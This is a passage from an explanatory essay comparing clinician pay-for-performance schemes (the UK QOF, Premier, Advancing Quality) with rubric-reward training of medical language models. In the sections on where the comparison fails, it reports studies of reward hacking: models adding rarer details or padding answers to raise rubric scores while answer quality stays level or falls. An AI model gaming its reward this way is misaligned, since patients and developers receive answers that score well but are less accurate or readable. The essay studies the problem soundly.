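# Checklist compliance and patient outcomes in medical AI trained on rubric rewards

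## How indicators pay clinicians and how rubrics train models

Under pay for performance, part of a doctor's or hospital's income depends on their results on set measures of care. In rubric training, a second model scores a language model's answers against a checklist, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Health systems have used pay for performance on a large scale since the early 2000s, and researchers have studied its effects in detail. Developers only began to publish medical models trained with rubrics in 2025. Both methods require someone to decide which items go on the list and how much each one counts, so the evidence on pay for performance may be useful to people who build or buy medical models.

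### Indicators, points and pounds

The UK scheme, the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF), began across the National Health Service (NHS) in April 2004. It applied to general practices, which in the UK are mostly small, doctor-owned organisations that provide publicly funded care under contract. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025), a review of 30 studies of the scheme, reports that it originally had more than 150 indicators and accounted for 20 to 25% of practice income. An indicator is one measured item, such as the share of diabetic patients whose feet the practice has examined. Practices knew the indicators before payments began because the NHS gave them a preparatory year in 2003–04.

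*How do individuals' health behaviours respond to an increase in the supply* (Fichera, Gray and Sutton, 2016) describes four domains of indicators: clinical care, organisation, additional services and patient experience. Practices earned points for their achievement on the indicators in each domain and were paid for each point, with adjustments for practice size and for how common the relevant diseases were among their patients. The clinical domain offered up to 550 points, worth about £41,250 to an average practice at the 2004/05 rate of £75 a point. The next year the rate rose to £125 and the maximum to £68,750. The 18 indicators that Fichera and colleagues studied, which included recording smoking and advising smokers to quit, carried 139 points in total, or £17,375 at the higher rate. Under a rule known as exception reporting, a practice could leave a patient out of an indicator's calculation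 for a stated reason.

Indicators differ in how directly they measure a patient's health. A process measure records what the practice did, such as taking a blood pressure reading. An intermediate outcome is a measurement linked to later health, such as blood pressure below a set limit. A patient outcome is what happens to the patient, such as recovery, a hospital admission, a stroke or death. Taking a reading requires only minutes and is almost entirely within the practice's control. Keeping blood pressure below the limit also depends on whether the patient takes the tablets. Whether the patient has a stroke depends on many more factors, and a stroke may happen years later or never.

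Ho and colleagues sort the QOF indicators they analysed into four types. Simple processes can fit into any consultation, while complex processes, such as retinal screening for diabetic patients, usually need separate arrangements. The other two types are intermediate outcomes and treatments such as influenza immunisation. None of the four is a patient outcome, so even if a practice earns every point for these indicators, the case for paying it rests on the assumption that the measured care leads to better health.

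### How a checklist becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, a scoring procedure gives the answer a number, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, but a parent's question about a feverish child has many acceptable answers and no answer key. A rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, makes such answers easier to score by splitting quality into parts that a grader can check one at a time. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, finds rubrics useful even where an answer key exists, since a right-or-wrong score ignores the reasoning behind the answer.

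*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to medicine and science. Its medical set has about 20,000 questions, with an average of 7.5 criteria each. A language model wrote the criteria from a reference answer and labelled each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall (a common or dangerous error). One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severely acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit for dissolved salts), but the reference answer is only about 150 mEq in those four hours, because rapid overcorrection can cause harm.

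During training the model writes several answers to the same question. The grader, another language model, then decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it. In the simplest version the reward is a normalised weighted sum:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

In this formula, w is the weight of a criterion, and c is 1 if the grader marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps the result between 0 and 1, so a question with twelve criteria counts no more than one with six. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. They reworded the pitfalls so that avoiding the error earns the credit. The table applies those weights to the bicarbonate rubric and four invented answers. Answer A works out the full 780 mEq and gives all of it without a warning. Answer B gives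 the safe dose and the reason for it but shows no working. Answer C does nearly everything, and answer D only warns against correcting too fast.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 | met | – | met | – |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | – | met | met | – |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 0.7 | – | met | met | – |
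| Shows the arithmetic | 0.7 | met | – | met | – |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | met | – | – | – |
| Says what the base deficit indicates | 0.3 | – | – | – | – |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | – | met | met | met |
| **Reward** | **5.3 in total** | **0.45** | **0.49** | **0.81** | **0.17** |

Answer A scores (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.7) ÷ 5.3 = 0.45, and answer B scores 2.6 ÷ 5.3 = 0.49. A doctor would hardly consider them nearly equal, but this formula gives A's working almost as many points as B's dose, reason and warning together. A weighted sum is only one way to combine criteria.

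The last step is to update the model. Most of these projects use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual calculation: subtract the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then divide by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. In the example, the average is 0.48, and the results are −0.12 for A, +0.04 for B, +1.45 for C and −1.37 for D. The program then changes the model's internal numbers slightly, making wording like C's more probable and wording like D's less so. A and B have little effect on the model. If all four answers had earned the same reward, the group would have had no effect, whatever the answers' quality.

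Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question. In the standard set-up, the model receives only one number per answer, without the rubric or an explanation of which criterion it missed.

Some rubrics also give negative weights to things an answer should not do. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives credit when such a fault is absent and divides the total by the sum of the weights' absolute values, which again keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

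### HealthBench, a test that is also training material

Much of the evidence on medical rubric training comes from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests that includes HealthBench, the test has 5,000 conversations between a model and either a member of the public or a health professional. Language models generated most of these conversations. For each one, 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote a separate rubric. The rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria, a little under ten per conversation, on matters such as accuracy, completeness and communication.

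The HealthBench Consensus subset has 3,671 conversations and 34 criteria that several physicians validated for critical behaviour, such as sending an emergency patient to hospital. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians still disagreed on these criteria in 22.5% of cases across 60,896 judgments. The HealthBench Hard subset has 1,000 conversations on which the leading models of the time scored below 32%.

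The scoring rule in *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) differs slightly from the formula above. The grader adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets, including the negative ones, and divides by the sum of the positive weights only. An answer therefore loses points for a fault but gains none for avoiding it.

HealthBench is open, and developers use it for both training and testing. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 of its conversations in one set of experiments and tested on 1,000 others. Ye and colleagues trained on the 4,000 conversations outside the Hard subset and tested on the Hard ones. In Ye's experiments, the same group of physicians wrote the criteria for training and testing. Gunjal's team trained on the physicians' criteria in one run and on model-written criteria in its other rubric runs, but used the physicians' criteria to score the tests in all of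 them. A higher score on the held-out conversations is good evidence that the model has learned what these physicians tend to ask for, but weaker evidence about anything their criteria leave out.

### The case for rubric rewards and the gains so far

The older way to train on open questions is to collect many pairs of answers, ask people which of each pair they prefer, and train a separate model to predict the preference. Gunjal and colleagues object that such models tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting, and that they need many comparisons. A physician can read a rubric, dispute an item and have it changed, which nobody can do with a learned preference score. The same team also had grader models of several sizes choose between a physician-approved answer and a deliberately altered one. Every grader chose correctly more often with a rubric, and the smallest ones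 gained most.

The paper reports a relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench over training on a grader's plain mark from 1 to 10. The best version gave the grader the whole rubric and asked for one overall mark instead of using the weighted sum. On 1,000 held-out conversations, training on plain marks produced a score of 23.9%. The score rose to 31.7% when the grader could compare each answer with a reference answer, and to 35.9% when it used rubrics that a model had written from reference answers. A reference answer alone therefore gave about two thirds of the improvement. Rubrics written by physicians did no better than the model-written ones, scoring 34.8%.

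Writing a rubric for every question costs money, and two groups have tried to spread that cost over many questions. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, condensed HealthBench criteria into 29 reusable ones and had a model select those relevant to each question. On held-out health-data tasks, a model with eight billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) scored 0.278 when trained on a single generic instruction to be helpful and 0.345 when trained with the 29 criteria. Both scores are based on the physicians' original rubrics, which makes this a fairer test than scoring the model on the criteria used to train it. The answers also became shorter, averaging 364 tokens (word fragments) compared with 683 for the untrained model. Yang's team also put the selected criteria into the prompt during training, so the reward may not account for all of the improvement.

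In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built HealthRubrics, a collection of rubrics for 7,034 medical questions that people had asked general chatbots. A model drafted the rubrics and 111 physicians helped revise them, which took 632 hours of physician time and cost about $15,000. The questions come from outside HealthBench, so gains on HealthBench are better evidence of general learning than gains from training on HealthBench itself. Compared with training on the unrevised drafts, training on the revised rubrics raised the smaller model's score from 46.9% to 51.0% on the whole of HealthBench, but only from 21.2% to 22.9% on the Hard subset. A larger model, also trained on 16,872 further questions, improved from 67.0 to 79.8 on the safety and ethics part of another medical test, but only from 54.9 to 59.8 on the reasoning part.

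Ye and colleagues reported the largest gain, using the model being trained as its own grader. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, more than tripled its score on HealthBench Hard, where a separate model, GPT-4.1, graded the final test. When a fixed copy of Qwen3-32B did the grading during training instead, the score still reached 44.6%, so most of the gain does not depend on self-grading.

| Work | Starting model | Rubric-training questions | HealthBench Hard before | After |
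|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 4,000 from HealthBench | 14.7 | 50.0 |
| Lyu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 7,034 from chatbot users | 5.2 | 22.9 |
| Lyu and colleagues | Qwen3-30B | the same and 16,872 more | 15.0 | 33.4 |
| *KMed-31B Technical Report* | Gemma-4-31B, answering directly | 10,000 simulated consultations | 22.95 | 41.87 |
| *KMed-31B Technical Report* | Gemma-4-31B, reasoning first | 10,000 simulated consultations | 23.80 | 51.48 |

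The rows show changes within each project and can't be used to rank the projects, because the grading models differ. The changes in the two KMed rows also have several causes. The Korean company NAVER trained its clinical-conversation specialist on written example answers, then on rubric rewards, and then merged it with other specialists that had trained on questions with known answers. This mixture was meant to avoid the loss of examination accuracy seen in ConRub-Med, a project the same report cites. Rubric training in that project raised a model's score on HealthBench Hard from 9.46 to 33.17, but its accuracy on a difficult multiple-choice examination fell from 22.41% to 17.55%. KMed-31B's examination scores stayed roughly level.

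Published documentation describes this kind of training for several medical models that anyone can download. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that its Chinese developer trained in several stages of reinforcement learning against clinical assessment criteria. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes its successor, which was trained with a rubric grader and a second checker that compares individual factual claims with medical sources. It scored 44.4 on HealthBench Hard. In *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) used rubric scores to train a separate scoring model, which then supplied the rewards for Shanzhi-M1. They report a score of 44.7 on HealthBench Hard. The most recent documented case is KMed-31B, from November 2026, which NAVER designed for hospitals that must keep patient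 data on their own machines.

### Where the comparison holds and where it may fail

Paying clinicians by indicators and training models on rubrics both reward a stand-in for good care. Mahmoud and colleagues call the rubric reward a proxy objective, since training raises the scores that a particular grader gives but may not improve the answers in other respects. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises but the quality it stands for stays the same or falls.

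Models shift towards what the rubric rewards. According to *Baichuan-M3*, once the earlier Baichuan-M2 had met the common criteria, it tended to gain a little more reward by adding rarer clinical details, which raised the risk of false statements. Ye and colleagues found that answers became more complete but also longer and less readable. Yang and colleagues warn that rubric rewards may lead a model to neglect clinically relevant things that no criterion measures. Researchers who study pay for performance have the same worry about clinicians.

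In QOF terms, a rubric consists almost entirely of process measures. Its criteria concern what the answer contains, such as a dose, a warning or a question for the patient. The QOF also paid for some intermediate outcomes, such as blood pressure control, but most HealthBench conversations involve no real patient whose blood pressure or recovery could be measured.

Every practice faced the same national indicators and could organise its staff and software around them. Most rubrics are written for a single question, and a model that never sees them can learn only what they have in common. This difference may favour the models, since it probably makes narrow gaming harder. A model can still learn habits that raise its score on nearly every list, such as mentioning one more thing. A short reusable list like the 29 criteria of Health-SCORE is closer to the QOF in this respect.

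The comparison between clinicians and models is weakest on motives. A general practitioner has an income to protect, gets tired, and may go on doing unpaid work out of professional pride. A model has no income, fatigue or pride, so findings that depend on money or morale may not apply to it. But it also has no conscience to protect the parts of care that the rubric doesn't score. The nearest substitute is a penalty that some developers add to the training for drifting too far from the base model (the model before rubric training). Yang and colleagues used this penalty, but Ye and colleagues left it out. A model can also run out of room in its answer, though not out of working hours as a surgery can. In Ye's experiments, the answers lengthened until they reached the permitted maximum.

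Training also gives feedback far more often than QOF, which rewarded practices by the financial year. The medical runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) produced 153,600 graded answers, from 300 steps with 64 questions per step and 8 answers per question. The settings that Ye and colleagues report imply about 160,000 answers and, with 11 criteria per answer on average, about 1.8 million separate verdicts. A model therefore has far more chances than a practice to find a weakness in a checklist, and it can do so without intending to, because GRPO reinforces whatever happened to score well.

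A developer can run experiments that no health service could. The QOF started everywhere in the UK at once, so Ho and colleagues had to estimate its effect by comparing what happened with a projection of earlier trends. Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same model four times with identical settings, using a weak and a strong grader in each of two subjects, so they could attribute differences within a subject to the grader. The unchanged base model also remains available for comparison. Yang's team needed about 30 hours of processor time for all its training and evaluation, or roughly four hours on a machine with eight graphics processors. A developer who suspects that one criterion does harm can remove it, train again from the same starting point and read the new answers the next day, but measuring how those answers affect patients takes as long as it would for any other change in care.

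## What paying for indicators changed in recorded care and in health

Practices' scores on the rewarded indicators rose soon after the QOF began. Some of that rise would have happened without the payments, because British general practice was already improving. A higher score also does not prove that patients became healthier. Researchers have tried to measure how much the payments themselves changed both scores and health in the QOF and in two hospital schemes, one in the United States and one in north-west England.

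### Recorded care against its earlier trend

Only 11 of the 30 studies that Ho and colleagues reviewed had data suitable for the numerical part of the review. A study needed at least three measurements before the change in payment and three after it, since a trend can't be drawn from one or two points. If the original researchers had not estimated the effect, Ho's team estimated it from published tables or from values read off graphs.

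The main method is interrupted time series analysis. Researchers fit a line to an indicator's results from before the payments, extend it into the following years, and measure the effect as the gap between the line and the actual results. Suppose practices had examined the feet of 60%, 63% and 66% of their diabetic patients in the three years before payment. At that rate of increase, they would have reached 69% after one year of payment and 75% after three. If the actual figure is 76% both times, the estimated effect is 7 points after one year and 1 point after three. A before-and-after comparison would give 10 points both times.

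The real results resemble this invented example. After one year, the median indicator was 6.1 percentage points above its trend, and 74 of 83 indicators were above theirs. After three years, the median was 0.7 points above trend, and only 40 of 72 indicators were above theirs. Scores were by then about where the earlier trend would have taken them, which doesn't mean that care had returned to its old level. The three-year results also varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 2.1 points below trend to 8.9 above. The team did not pool them into one average effect because it doubted that a single true value existed.

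| Type of indicator | Example | Median effect at one year | Median effect at three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple process | Recording blood pressure | +5.8 | +0.6 |
| Complex process | Screening diabetic patients' retinas | +24.3 | +10.1 |
| Intermediate outcome | Blood pressure below a set limit | +2.6 | −0.7 |
| Treatment | Influenza immunisation | +3.8 | +3.2 |
| **All indicators** | | **+6.1** | **+0.7** |

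Complex processes gained most, probably because many practices had no arrangements for them and payment gave them a reason to make some. The gains in treatment were small but lasted, and the largest were all for influenza immunisation. Intermediate outcomes, the type of indicator closest to health, gained least.

Even the small gain in intermediate outcomes may partly reflect better record-keeping. The QOF counted patients without a recorded reading as having missed the target. A practice with 100 patients who have high blood pressure might measure 60 of them and find 45 below the limit, for a score of 45%. If nobody's blood pressure changed and the practice measured all 100 the next year, again finding three quarters below the limit, its score would rise to 75%.

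Some of the studies that Ho's team could only describe in words found similar results. Practices recorded more risk factors for people with serious mental illness but did not start more of them on drugs that protect the heart. Researchers also found no change in prescribing for high blood pressure. Diabetic patients' blood pressure and cholesterol control improved, but their blood sugar control got worse. There was also some gaming, which accounts for another part of the recorded gains.

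### Ceilings and starting points

An indicator that already stands at 95% can gain at most five percentage points, a limit researchers call a ceiling effect. In the QOF, the lower an indicator started, the more it tended to gain. The correlation between an indicator's level in the year before payment and its later gain was −0.77 at one year and −0.63 at three, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

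Ceilings also distort the method, because a straight-line projection can rise past 100%. When this happened, Ho's team gave no three-year estimate, which is one reason the number of indicators fell from 83 to 72. When the line stops just short of 100%, the prediction is probably too high, and the team accepts that it may have underestimated the QOF's effect for this reason. But it found similar patterns in indicators that were some way below the maximum, so ceilings are unlikely to explain all of the fading.

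The analysis also depends on the uncertain assumption that the old trend would have continued. Before 2004, national guidelines and other programmes were already raising the scores. If those efforts were losing their effect, the payments achieved more than estimated.

Practices scored close to the maximum in the first year of the points system. Downing, Rudge and colleagues (2007), in *Do the UK government's new Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF) scores*, examined that year's results for 94 practices in two neighbouring areas of the West Midlands. The median clinical scores in the two areas were 531.5 and 545.9 out of 550. Most practices earned all 100 points for patient experience, and the researchers dropped that domain because it hardly varied. When nearly all practices score close to the maximum, patients and payers can learn very little from the total about which practice is better.

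### Admissions and deaths after the QOF

The best evidence of a benefit to health comes from emergency admissions. Forbes, Marchand and colleagues (2017), in *The role of the Quality and Outcomes Framework in the care*, summarise a study by Harrison and colleagues of all English practices from 1998 to 2010. Harrison's team compared emergency admissions for conditions that the QOF covered with admissions that good primary care can also prevent but for conditions the QOF didn't cover, and with admissions that primary care can't prevent. In 2003 the covered and uncovered preventable conditions had similar rates. By 2010 the rate for the covered conditions was 8% lower than for the uncovered ones and 11% lower than for the unpreventable emergencies.

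Total emergency admissions were rising over these years, so this was slower growth rather than a fall. Most of the difference came from coronary heart disease. Other programmes also targeted these conditions, and both Forbes's and Ho's teams warn that the QOF may not have been the cause. Still, the study had two comparison groups and a similar starting point, and the gap widened from about 3% in the first year. A benefit is plausible, though its size is uncertain.

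Comparisons of high-scoring and low-scoring practices are less informative. Downing's team found only small and inconsistent links between a practice's score and its patients' emergency admissions, and none with deaths. Poverty in the area where patients lived mattered much more. Gutacker, Mason and colleagues (2015), in *Does the quality and outcomes framework reduce psychiatric admissions*, studied 8,234 English practices and found that psychiatric admissions were 0.19% higher for each extra 1% of patients with serious mental illness who had their annual review. A careful review may uncover people who need hospital treatment, or practices may carry out the review after a patient comes home from hospital.

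Xiao, Núñez-Elvira and Kristensen (2025), in *How does the quality of outcomes framework impact on the quality*, found a more encouraging result. Diabetic patients of higher-scoring practices reported a slightly better quality of life. The link was not statistically significant for changes within each practice, but scores changed so little that this was a weak test. Forbes's team excluded comparisons between higher- and lower-scoring practices from its review because nearly all practices scored high and other differences between them could explain the results.

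*Long-term evidence for the effect of pay-for-performance in primary care on mortality* (Ryan, Krinsky and colleagues, 2016) compared the UK with other rich countries between 1994 and 2010. It counted deaths before age 75 from seven groups of conditions that the QOF targeted, including heart disease, stroke and diabetes. In an ordinary comparison with 27 countries, the UK had an estimated 12.8 fewer deaths per 100,000 people than it would have had without the QOF.

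That figure was misleading. Before the QOF began, deaths from these conditions were already falling faster in the UK than in the other countries, by about 1.5 per 100,000 each year. The midpoints of the periods before and after the QOF are eight and a half years apart, so the earlier difference in trends alone would have produced a gap of about 12.7 per 100,000 if it had continued. In the same comparison, the QOF also appeared to prevent cancer deaths, although its cancer indicators accounted for less than 1% of the clinical payments and there was no good evidence that they affected survival.

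Ryan's team therefore built a "synthetic UK", a weighted mixture of countries whose earlier death rates closely matched the British ones. Ireland made up about a quarter of it, the United States 17%, Australia 16%, and eight other countries the rest. The estimate shrank to 3.7 fewer deaths per 100,000 when the UK was compared with this mixture, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.2 fewer to 0.8 more. The result is compatible with no effect or a modest benefit.

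The size of the shortfall is hard to judge. An earlier projection, based on the recorded improvements and clinical trial results, was 11 fewer deaths per 100,000 in 2004. The interval above seems to rule that out, but Ryan's team also gives an interval calculated another way, which runs from 23 fewer deaths to 16 more, so the study could have missed a real effect. The team does not think the study ended too early, because drugs and lower risk factors can reduce heart deaths within a few years.

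Good indicators might fail to reduce deaths for several reasons. Some of the recorded improvement may have been better record-keeping. The targets may have been too easy, or the rewarded care may have had little direct effect on survival. Forbes's team adds that treatments usually work less well in everyday practice than in trials with carefully selected patients, and that income, housing and air quality may matter more than anything a doctor's surgery does.

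The estimated effect of a payment scheme can depend heavily on how similar the compared patients are. *Impact of pay-for-performance on mortality in diabetes patients in Taiwan* found that patients in a payment scheme died at about three quarters of the rate of patients outside it over five years. After the researchers adjusted for 35 differences between the two groups, the gap shrank to 11% and was no longer statistically significant.

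### Premier: better scores and the same death rate

Deaths are easier to study in hospitals, because many patients with heart attacks or pneumonia die within weeks. Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, ran the Premier Hospital Quality Incentive Demonstration with 252 volunteer hospitals from 2003 to 2009. The best hospitals received annual bonuses of 1 or 2% of their Medicare payments, according to *Testing the Incentive Power of Pay for Performance* (Irshad, Janko and Koshy, 2013). Most of the roughly three dozen measures concerned processes, such as giving antibiotics on time, but the scheme also rewarded survival after heart attacks and heart bypass surgery.

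Jha, Joynt and colleagues (2012), in *The Long-Term Effect of Premier Pay for Performance on Patient Outcomes*, compared these hospitals with 3,363 others, using records of more than six million patients. They measured deaths within 30 days among patients admitted for heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia or bypass surgery.

| Patients who died within 30 days | Premier hospitals | Other hospitals |
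|---|---|---|
| All hospitals, at the start | 12.33% | 12.40% |
| All hospitals, after six years | 11.82% | 11.74% |
| Hospitals with poor results at the start, at the start | 15.12% | 14.73% |
| The same hospitals, after six years | 13.37% | 13.21% |

Death rates fell at practically the same speed in the Premier hospitals and the unpaid hospitals. The scheme did not help the hospitals that began with poor results either, although they had the most room to improve. Results were no better for heart attacks and bypass surgery, where the scheme paid for survival directly, than for heart failure and pneumonia, where it did not. At the end, the difference was 0.08 points in favour of the unpaid hospitals. The estimate is fairly precise because there were so many patients, and the confidence interval includes a Premier advantage of at most 0.3 points.

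The comparison hospitals also published their results, so the study measured the effect of adding payments to public reporting. It can't show whether measuring and publishing results saved lives, because both groups did so. The Premier hospitals had volunteered, and 90% of them were private non-profits, compared with 61% of the others. Volunteers are probably more eager to improve than the average hospital, which would tend to make the scheme look better than it was.

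Premier, which ran the scheme, replied that its hospitals had raised their quality scores by 18.6% and improved faster than matched hospitals. According to HealthLeaders Media, Premier conceded that it was still unclear whether those measures improved outcomes such as mortality. Arnold Epstein, one of Jha's co-authors, gave a simpler explanation in a statement from the Harvard School of Public Health, saying that the incentives were small and patient outcomes were not the main focus.

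A later study, which Healthcare Dive summarises, compared the Premier hospitals with hospitals that joined a national payment programme afterwards. The Premier hospitals started with better process scores, but the others caught up, presumably because the scores had reached a ceiling. Extra time did not help, and the researchers concluded that it was unlikely to make such programmes succeed for patients.

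### Advancing Quality: an early fall in deaths

England copied the Premier scheme and at first got a different result. Advancing Quality began in October 2008 in all 24 acute hospital organisations in the north-west, a region of 6.8 million people. *A qualitative and quantitative evaluation of the Advancing Quality pay-for-performance programme* (McDonald, Boaden and colleagues, 2015) explains how it worked. In the first year, the top quarter of hospitals earned a 4% bonus and the next quarter 2%, and no hospital lost money. For pneumonia, hospitals had to check the patient's oxygen level within a day, take a blood culture before giving antibiotics, choose the right antibiotic, give the first dose within six hours and advise smokers to quit.

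Sutton, Nikolova and colleagues (2012), in *Reduced mortality with hospital pay for performance in England*, compared deaths in the 18 months before and the 18 months after the scheme began. They counted patients with pneumonia, heart failure or heart attack who died in hospital within 30 days of admission. As a check, they also counted deaths from six conditions the scheme did not reward, such as kidney failure and blood clots in the lung. The death rates below allow for differences in patients' age, illnesses and other risks.

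| Conditions | Region | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded | North-west | 21.9% | 20.1% | −1.8 |
| Rewarded | Rest of England | 20.2% | 19.3% | −0.9 |
| Unrewarded | North-west | 13.1% | 12.1% | −1.0 |
| Unrewarded | Rest of England | 12.0% | 10.7% | −1.3 |

For the rewarded conditions, the north-west improved by 0.9 points more than the rest of England. This is a difference-in-differences estimate, the change in one group minus the change in another. Sutton's team then subtracted the corresponding figure for the unrewarded conditions, to account for any general improvement or decline in the region's hospitals. The north-west had improved by 0.3 points less on those conditions, so the difference is 1.2 points. The full statistical model gives 1.3, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 2.1, which the researchers estimated as 890 fewer deaths in 18 months.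 Only the result for pneumonia was statistically significant by itself.

About a quarter of that estimate therefore comes from patients with unrewarded conditions doing slightly worse than those elsewhere. That difference may be chance, but if the scheme drew staff away from these patients, the harm to them would increase the estimated benefit. The simpler comparison of rewarded conditions between regions avoids this problem and still shows a significant improvement of 0.9 points.

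Sutton's team could not say what had caused the fall. According to Cardiovascular Business, the team pointed out several differences from Premier: larger bonuses, a better chance of earning one, and regular face-to-face meetings where the American hospitals had used webinars. Hospitals also hired specialist nurses. McDonald's team put the total cost of the first 18 months at just over £13 million, of which incentives made up £5 million. Because the bonuses were part of a large improvement programme, these results can't separate their effect from that of the other changes.

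### Why the later English result was different

*Long-term effect of hospital pay for performance on mortality in England* (Kristensen, Meacock and colleagues, 2014) followed the same scheme for another two years. Deaths from the rewarded conditions continued to fall in the north-west, but they fell by 0.7 points more elsewhere. After 42 months the region's advantage over its starting position was 0.1 points, indistinguishable from zero. The hospitals' recorded performance on the rewarded processes kept rising. McDonald and colleagues report that it rose particularly for heart failure and pneumonia, yet pneumonia was where the region lost most of its lead in survival.

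One possible cause is a change in the payments. From April 2010, when the second period of the study began, hospitals no longer competed for bonuses but stood to lose part of their expected income if they missed a target. The amount of money at stake stayed about the same. It is impossible to separate the effect of the new rules from the effect of time, but process scores kept rising, which suggests that hospitals still responded to the incentives.

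Other hospitals may also have learned from the scheme. Two other regions adopted a version of it, and if their patients benefited too, the north-west's lead would shrink even if its own patients did no worse. Deaths did fall faster in those two regions than in the remaining ones, but the difference was significant only for heart attacks. The north-west lost its lead mainly in pneumonia, so the scheme's influence on other hospitals explains the change rather poorly.

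The benefits may also have spread within the hospitals. In the later period, mortality from unrewarded conditions fell by 1.2 percentage points more in the north-west than elsewhere, with the largest fall among patients whose specialists also treated the rewarded conditions. Such a spread would be a success for the scheme, and it would mean that comparing patients with rewarded and unrewarded conditions understates the benefit. But it can't explain why patients with the rewarded conditions lost their advantage over similar patients in other regions.

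The early lead may also have been partly chance or a temporary difference between regions. *History Bias, Study Design, and the Unfulfilled Promise of Pay-for-Performance Policies* criticises the first study, noting that death rates were falling across England before the scheme began. Sutton's team had tested for this and found similar earlier trends in both areas, so the criticism does not settle the matter. McDonald's team does not determine whether the improvement faded or spread. The evidence that it spread is modest, and a short-lived improvement seems more likely.

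The scheme's own measures do not resolve the question. Hospitals with better process scores had fewer deaths on some measures, but the difference was larger than the scored care could plausibly produce. Advice to stop smoking, for instance, is unlikely to save a pneumonia patient within a month. A hospital that reliably records such advice may have fewer deaths because it is well run in other ways. If so, the score is a useful sign of good care, but raising the score alone would do little for patients.

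Random allocation would remove most of this uncertainty, but few health services have introduced their payment schemes that way. The critique of history bias describes a trial that randomly assigned doctors to ordinary pay or to a scheme that paid up to $1,024 for each patient who reached a cholesterol target. It cites the trial as evidence that paying doctors for measured performance does not improve outcomes.

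### Reading a training curve

A training curve plots the average rubric reward against the number of training steps, and it nearly always rises. Comparing the trained model only with its base model is like comparing a hospital's death rate before and after a bonus scheme. A better comparison is with the same base model given the same questions and the same amount of training but a different reward, ideally over several runs to show how much the results vary by chance. In experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, giving the grader a reference answer produced about two thirds of the gain over plain marks. A buyer whose supplier could have done that should credit the rubrics with only the remaining third. Using the same base model matters even more when a supplier compares this year's rubric-trained model with last year's product, because the newer base model may account for most of the gain.

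Results need to be broken down by criterion, with the starting rate beside each gain, because some criteria start close to 100%. If a model already tells 96% of patients with chest pain to call an ambulance, training can add at most four percentage points, though those four points may matter more than a rise from 30% to 60% in offering a follow-up question. The failure rate is more informative for such a criterion, because a rise from 96% to 98% cuts failures by half. A training curve can also go flat while the answers still have faults that the rubric doesn't cover, because GRPO depends on differences between scores and can stall once every answer earns full marks.

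A rise in rubric reward also can't be converted into a number of patients helped. The projection of 11 fewer deaths per 100,000 was based on indicators with trial evidence, and the best later estimate was a third of that and uncertain. Most rubric criteria have no such evidence, and they are less directly connected to health than the processes in the QOF. A practice had to give an immunisation to earn points for it, whereas a model is rewarded for recommending one, and the patient still has to read the answer, believe it and make the appointment.

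## Finding what the rubric leaves out

Unscored parts of care can get worse while the score rises, sometimes because it rises. Economists explained how this can happen more than ten years before the QOF began. Researchers later used the QOF to estimate how much unrewarded care suffered, and a 2026 experiment found a similar problem in a medical model.

### Why rewarding one task can reduce another

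Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers with several duties, only some of which an employer can measure. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to give up teaching curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills on the test. The model allows for both outcomes, because a bonus influences how hard people work and how they divide their attention.

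Suppose a doctor has ten hours and spends m of them on measured care and u on unmeasured care. The benefit to patients' health is 2√m + 2√u, so each extra hour on either kind of care adds less than the hour before. Without a bonus, the doctor divides the time equally.

| Hours on measured and unmeasured care | Measured part | Unmeasured part | Total health | Change in measured part | Change in total |
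|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 8.94 | – | – |
| 6 and 4 | 4.90 | 4.00 | 8.90 | +10% | −0.5% |
| 8 and 2 | 5.66 | 2.83 | 8.49 | +26% | −5% |
| 10 and 0 | 6.32 | 0.00 | 6.32 | +41% | −29% |

If a bonus moves the doctor from 5 hours each on measured and unmeasured work to 8 and 2, the payer sees a 26% improvement while patients are 5% worse off. Moving the first hour does almost no harm, but moving the last few does a great deal.

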